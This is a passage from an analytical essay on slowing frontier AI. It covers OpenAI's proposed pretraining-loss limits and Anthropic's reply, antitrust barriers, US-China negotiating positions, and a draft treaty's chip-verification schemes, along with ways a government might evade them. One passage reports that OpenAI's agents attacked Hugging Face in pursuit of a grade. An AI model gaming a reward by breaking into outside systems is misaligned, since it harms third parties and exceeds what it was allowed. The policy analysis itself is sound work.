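A good predictor is also a good compressor, because predictable text takes fewer bits to store. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, so a limit on loss might catch dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where he also expects existing alignment checks to work less well. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He left the industry to settle the first limit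 and its milestone.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over a cap on compute, the easiest of Leicht's input limits to check, because a loss limit would also register progress made without more compute. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of the same compute, according to a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

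Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, which gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that these losses fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February. At the new rate, models would pass through Pachocki's window in less than seven weeks instead of about eleven months, so companies that want a limit there have little time to negotiate it.

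On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea part of a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that wanting to keep people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose that the limits evolve, and that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

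In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary that borrows their title, the education researcher Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But a limit that moves can still constrain developers if the condition for moving it is hard to meet and someone else decides whether it has been met. If each company decides for itself, the scheme adds little to what OpenAI did in September, when it stopped and restarted on its own judgement.

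Anthropic's answer came on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his company's own loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. He values loss as a research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, he thinks it has three faults:

- It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it takes no account of reinforcement learning.
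- Companies could easily game it.
- It would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where the limit would not apply.

The third fault is the most serious for safety. A company could keep its pretrained model just under the limit and then make it far more capable by rewarding it for success at tasks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a grade, so a rule that encouraged developers to rely more on rewards might make such behaviour more common.

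Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, the LessWrong writer Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 690. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.69. If the other divides it into 1,250, its loss per token is 0.55, and it would seem to have passed a limit that the first has only just reached. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this. Choosing the test passage is harder, because OpenAI measured its models on text from its own private code, which it would be unlikely to share with competitors, and a company that knew the passage in advance could train on it.

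Perplexity could still be one measure among several, as Pachocki proposed. The exchange is also slight evidence against the race argument, because OpenAI gave away something useful to its rivals, and within two weeks its closest rival did the same.

### The antitrust obstacle

American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint promise to build less capable models could look like such an agreement. On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported.

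The subscribers have to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege more than similar behavior by companies. Several chief executives endorsed one essay within hours, which suggests an agreement more than silence would, but each can say he was giving his own opinion of a public document.

A real pact to slow down would face more legal trouble, even if its motives were good. In the 1970s a society of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978 and refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. The precedent closely fits the case for pacing AI development, which is also that competition creates danger.

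Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies talk about safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the idea in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to build might also discuss prices. But guidance binds only the agencies that issue it, so private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers could still sue.

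If Congress made every frontier company wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, the companies would avoid the antitrust problem because they would not need to agree with one another. Without such a law, the safest course is for each company to publish and adopt its own limit, and Kaplan does describe OpenAI's proposal as one that laboratories could follow "individually". But each company could also abandon its limit on its own. Antitrust law therefore does not prevent companies from slowing down, but it steers them towards unenforceable promises, which are likely to fail if the race argument is right.

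### Did the pace fall?

The released models show no sign of a slowdown. On November 9, eight weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equaled about four months of progress at that rate and put the frontier above the earlier trend. On November 17, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2.

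An accelerationist could fairly say that the companies talked about slowing down while they sped up. The loss figures fit that claim, but their trend changed in February, before any of the pauses, so they cannot show what effect the pauses had.

The index cannot yet show whether the pauses slowed progress either. Developers take months to train and test a model, and they had probably done most of the work on the November models before anyone agreed to slow down. The pauses were also too short to stand out. At 14 points a year, losing eleven days of progress would lower the score by 0.4 points and losing six weeks would lower it by 1.6, both far less than the jump from one record to the next. Progress was already accelerating, so the score might have been even higher without the pauses, but nobody can measure their effect without knowing how fast the companies would otherwise have gone.

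Measurements from inside the companies could show a slowdown sooner than benchmarks do. Anthropic has proposed three: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents' actions, and how it divides its compute. It published a snapshot of its own figures and expects them to change if the industry coordinates on pacing. An embedded evaluator could notice within weeks if a company claimed to be slowing down while devoting a growing share of its compute to more capable models.

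What happened to the company that stopped matters as much for the race argument. OpenAI lost eleven days of frontier training in September and was still level with the leader in November, so the short halt did not make it fall behind. This is a weak test, because no rival could do much with eleven days. Anthropic is risking more by giving its competitors at least six weeks in a field where the leader may be only a few months ahead. Neither OpenAI nor Google has said that it will hold back its own next model to match. Anthropic will start pretraining its next model in January at the earliest, and it won't be clear until well into 2027 whether a rival has used the time to overtake it.

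## Would the United States and China agree to slow down, and could they check each other?

Congress could slow down every American company by law, but only an agreement with China would cover the Chinese ones. According to the race argument, no such agreement could bind a rival. One or both governments might refuse, or both might want a deal but reject it because neither could tell whether the other was keeping its word.

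### What Washington wants

The Trump administration has mostly treated AI as a contest that America must win. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 predicted that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", which the consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) quotes with approval. In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order that would have asked companies to coordinate with the government before releasing their most advanced models. The scheme was voluntary, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Trump Delays AI Executive Order Amid Fears US Could Lose Ground* (2026), but he still worried that it would get in the way. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, as Dang and Quaggin report in *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep 'lead' over China*.

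He later accepted some oversight, as long as companies could decline it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes two executive actions from that summer as voluntary, focused on security and meant to put adoption first. A voluntary pre-release review of new models began in August.

On September 13, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, and that he blamed "negative forces" for warning of things that would not happen. He also said that winning would help to deal with the risks. Winning may help with the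 risk from Chinese AI, but it does nothing to keep an American system under control. House Speaker Mike Johnson also rejected a moratorium.

Trump did not say that he would slow down if China did. If he would rather race and stay ahead than have both countries slow down, he has no reason to want a deal, however good the inspections are. But he gave this answer at a golf tournament, and it is weak evidence of what he would accept in a negotiation.

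At the other extreme, a bill by Sanders and Casar would halt advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Congress as divided and inactive and thinks major safety legislation is unlikely before a serious incident.

Supporters of the race argument can easily attack the bill because an American law cannot stop Chinese companies. But a law of this kind could also make an agreement with China easier. A Chinese negotiator has good reason to doubt that an American president can hold American companies back, or that the next president will keep the promise. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, but he could not have revoked a statute.

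### What Beijing wants

On December 2, at a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese advisers rejected the American companies' calls for a slowdown. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He opposed restrictions adopted "simply because of one concern or another" and thought regulation should make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, takes the remarks from a South China Morning Post report.

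Gao advises the government and does not speak for it, but his view makes sense for a country that is behind, because America would keep its lead if everyone slowed down equally. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan in 1946 for a similar reason. A deal that China could accept might therefore have to set the same ceiling for both countries, so that China could still reach it, instead of slowing both equally.

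Other speakers at the forum were more interested in rules. According to Xinhua, Harry Shum, chair of the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, said the question had moved from what AI can do to what it should do. He called for clear laws and practical standards but did not propose slowing down either.

Chinese officials talk more about cooperation than Gao does. In May a foreign ministry spokesman said the two countries "should work together to promote the development and governance of AI" (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*). In November Xi Jinping told Trump that they should coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure AI always stays under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Taken literally, that would rule out building a superintelligence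 that nobody could stop, but Xi did not say what China would give up to prevent one.

Chinese specialists favour small steps. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests narrower projects: exchanges on how to test models, AI emergency drills, shared definitions, and a way to notify each other of incidents. She also worries that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

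### What the two governments have agreed

The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted the export controls on chips lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

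Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start AI talks again. The first meeting was in September, as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Expectations were low, and an analyst quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* thought the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

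The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed the whole technology. The talks are not specifically about machines that far exceed human ability. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the new term. But the Chinese government's own statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls the talks the AI Dialogue.

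At their Washington summit on September 25, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. They adopted no binding limits, and Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

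Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement. He added that American laboratories must keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account by Xiong includes Xi's remark about human control but no military agreement.

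The two governments can evidently agree about AI when they have to give up little. Neither wants a computer to start a war, so neither has much reason to break a promise to keep humans involved. That helps, because satellites cannot show whether an officer really thought about a machine's advice before approving it. The incident channel is weak for a different reason, which is that a government can report only what it knows, and even OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face break-in at the time. A slowdown would require both countries to give up far more, and neither has offered one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

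### A draft treaty

In 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed a strict agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, potentially for decades. The restrictions might end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and governments had safeguards against misuse.

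The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. The ceiling is low enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

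The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so small. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Larger hidden clusters would be much faster. The table assumes that the chips work together efficiently and that each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling:

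| Hidden H100s | Power needed | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 2 years | 198 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days |

At the draft's ceiling, a secret training run could finish between monthly inspections, so inspectors would have to find the chips before anyone used them. If the ceiling were a hundred times higher, they would have months to find a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips.

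### Finding the chips

Verification would start at the factories that make advanced chips. Few companies can make these chips, so inspectors could count new ones as they leave the production line and track them to a data centre. China would have to let inspectors into its own chip plants too, but they would have fairly little output to track there, since Huawei produces far less compute than Nvidia.

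Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They argue that this work is unavoidable even though new chips will soon far outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. Smuggled chips are an obvious problem because smugglers have reason to avoid leaving records.

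Electricity use and satellite images can help detect the largest sites. A site with 100,000 H100s uses as much power as a small city, and researchers have already estimated the size of Huawei's flagship data centre from satellite images. But a site with 1,000 chips could pass for an ordinary business. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Developers can also make a training run harder to detect by spreading it across several sites.

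Once inspectors have found the declared chips, they can count them and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. They could start at once if governments let them in.

A later system might need fewer visits. Each chip would hold a secret digital key and use it to sign replies to servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. This would reveal the chip's rough location without giving foreigners access to the building. But someone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the method.

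### Finding out what the chips are doing

A data centre full of AI chips could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Its operator could show that it isn't training one by keeping a record of every job and proving that the recorded jobs leave too few chip-hours for a violation.

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours at the speed assumed above. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the forbidden run would use 3.9% of them. An operator might hide it by falsifying that share of its records. Inspectors could pick jobs at random and run them again to see whether the results match. If a share *f* of the records is false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one false record is

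P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of catching the operator, if every false record fails when checked:

| Chips at the site | Training limit | Share of a month's chip-hours a violation needs | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^24 FLOP | 3.9% | 77 |
| 100,000 | 10^24 FLOP | 0.39% | 775 |
| 100,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 39% | 7 |

A higher limit is much easier to check because an operator who breaks it has to hide more. An operator could still spread the run over a year and falsify a smaller share each month, so inspectors would have to keep checking.

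Finding somewhere to repeat the computing jobs is difficult because a company will not hand its code to a foreign government, which in turn will not trust a computer the company controls. Scher and Thiergart propose running the checks in data centres that both sides trust not to leak secrets, but acknowledge that building them would be "a tall order".

Inspectors could limit the connections between chips without seeing any code. They could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely within each group but only slowly with the outside. Chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging updates to it. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of updates at two bytes per parameter is two terabytes. Sending it once over a connection that carries one megabyte a second would take 23 days, and training needs thousands of exchanges. But the same connection could carry more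 than 100,000 words of text a second, enough for a busy chatbot.

Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising because it needs only physical access and small changes to existing equipment. But it works better with a high ceiling on training compute, because a single group of 128 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP by itself in three months. Developers might also learn to train with fewer or smaller exchanges of data.

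A more ambitious method would put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and control which other chips the AI chip connects to. A sealed case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

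Inspectors could also test the finished models, but they would need to know that they were testing the same model the company used. Some Nvidia chips have secure areas that can run code approved by both sides while keeping the model hidden from the tester and the test hidden from the company. These areas may not withstand attacks by a well-funded intelligence service, and even with perfect security, inspectors would learn only about what the test can measure.

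People may reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. An engineer at a secret project knows what the chips are for, so Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for checking many kinds of promise. These methods would probably work less well in China, where whistleblowers have less protection from the state. The West learned much of what it knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector, but he defected 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons.

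### How a government could get round the checks

Better algorithms are the most serious problem, because they reduce the number of chips a violator has to hide. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would have to report, could match a run of 10^24 FLOP today. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to five after one year and to one after about two and a half. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong as well as impractical.

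The efficiency gains of 2026 suggest that the compute needed may now be falling faster. If it fell tenfold each year, the four years would shrink to two. A single invention can also cause a large drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

They would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, few enough for governments to interview and watch. This is the most intrusive part of the draft and has probably aged the worst, because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. A government could assign the forbidden research to AI systems, which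 inspectors cannot interview, although it would still have to hide the chips they ran on.

Scher and colleagues warned that if developers trained an AI that could automate much of AI research before the treaty took effect, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. METR found it plausible that by July 2026 Anthropic's models had already passed an early warning threshold for speeding up research. A treaty drafted today might need to include those stricter controls from the start.

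Open-weight models create a similar difficulty. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 already has the product of a large training run and can improve it with a much smaller one. A treaty could only stop companies from publishing stronger models.

A government could also run a secret project. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them once they understood how much power superintelligence could bring. A determined state would spread its chips among many small sites. Inspectors might then have to watch even data centres with a few thousand chips, which would make verification slower and more expensive.

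### What inspectors could use now

By 2026 governments could already use some of these checks, but Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the technical ones still needed years of development. Better access can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector in a data centre can confirm that the chips are there even if they cannot report their own location.

| Check | Readiness | Main weakness |
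|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Usable now, with access | Covers only sites that inspectors know about |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Usable now | Miss small sites and do not show what the chips are doing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now | Depend on people being free to talk |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Small changes to existing technology | New training methods might need less exchange |
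| Secure tests of finished models | Simple versions close to ready in 2024 | Tests may miss the danger |
| Secure processors beside chips | Under two years for one version | A state might defeat the protection |
| Repeating jobs in a trusted data centre | Needs development | Both sides must trust the same machines |
| Chips that report their location | Needs development | Someone could steal the key |

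The United States and China could start checking each other's large declared data centres within months if both allowed inspections, so the claim that nobody could verify an agreement is too strong. They would be much less sure that the other had no small secret project, and would have to rely on spies and informants to find one.

Letting inspectors in is itself a large concession. Inspectors in an American data centre might learn how a leading company trains its models, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. They also admit that the treaty would give up America's lead. Trump has said he wants to keep that lead, so for now his unwillingness is a bigger obstacle than the missing technology.

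### Punishing violations

The treaty's members would also need a way to stop the violations they detect. Scher and colleagues propose that members first cut off the supply of chips and chipmaking machines to countries that stay outside the treaty. If a government or group was building superintelligence, members would use diplomacy and sanctions, and then any other means they had to disrupt the work, possibly including the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

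The United States and China together could put enormous pressure on almost any other country, but it is much less clear who would punish one of them for breaking the treaty. They would run its executive council, no court could make either comply, and sanctions would hurt both economies. The most credible penalty is that the other side would start racing again.

How well that works depends on the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build a dangerous system after openly leaving the treaty. The draft lets countries keep their chips for permitted uses, so the breakout time might be short. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but people would lose much of the benefit of existing AI.

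A short breakout time is less alarming when both sides have it. If China suddenly left the treaty, America could restart its own data centres the same day, so China would gain little. The danger comes from secret work done beforehand. A country that had spent two years improving its algorithms could start far ahead, and its rival might not know by how much.

Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding members of an agreement with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. China wants American chips, so the United States might, for example, sell them only to Chinese data centres that admit inspectors. Each sale would make China's compute easier to monitor, but it would also reduce America's lead. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the United States should refuse to trade chips for promises of safety, which is sensible if the promises cannot be checked.

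### Why a smaller deal would be easier

A one-year agreement needs fewer countries than a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only America stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If America and China both stopped, without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two governments might therefore gain the year or two that Amodei wants without persuading or policing other countries.

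The inspectors' job would also get harder over time because algorithms improve threefold each year. A limit that is safe today would be three times too loose after one year and 81 times too loose after four. In a short agreement, governments could accept this loosening or lower the limit when they renewed the deal, and they might not need to restrict research.

The limit could also be set higher, near the level of the best existing models. That would not affect hospitals, factories or ordinary software companies, and it would let Chinese developers catch up to that level, so Gao's objection that restrictions hinder development would be weaker. Inspectors could concentrate on a few dozen very large data centres, and each side would know that a small hidden cluster could not make much progress before the agreement ended.

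The tradeoff is weaker protection. A high limit on training runs would not stop companies from making existing models more capable with reinforcement learning, or from using them to do research. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still not be long enough to solve alignment. Capabilities could also jump suddenly when a short deal ended, as in the overhang argument.

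The two countries do not have to choose the final form of an agreement now. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, beginning with openness and trust-building measures, as governments have often done in arms control. The incident channel and the planned exchange of testing methods could serve as a first stage, though neither government has described them that way. In a second stage, each country might declare its largest data centres and let the other's inspectors count the chips, without limiting how they were used. Neither would have to slow down, and each would learn how much the other was willing to reveal.
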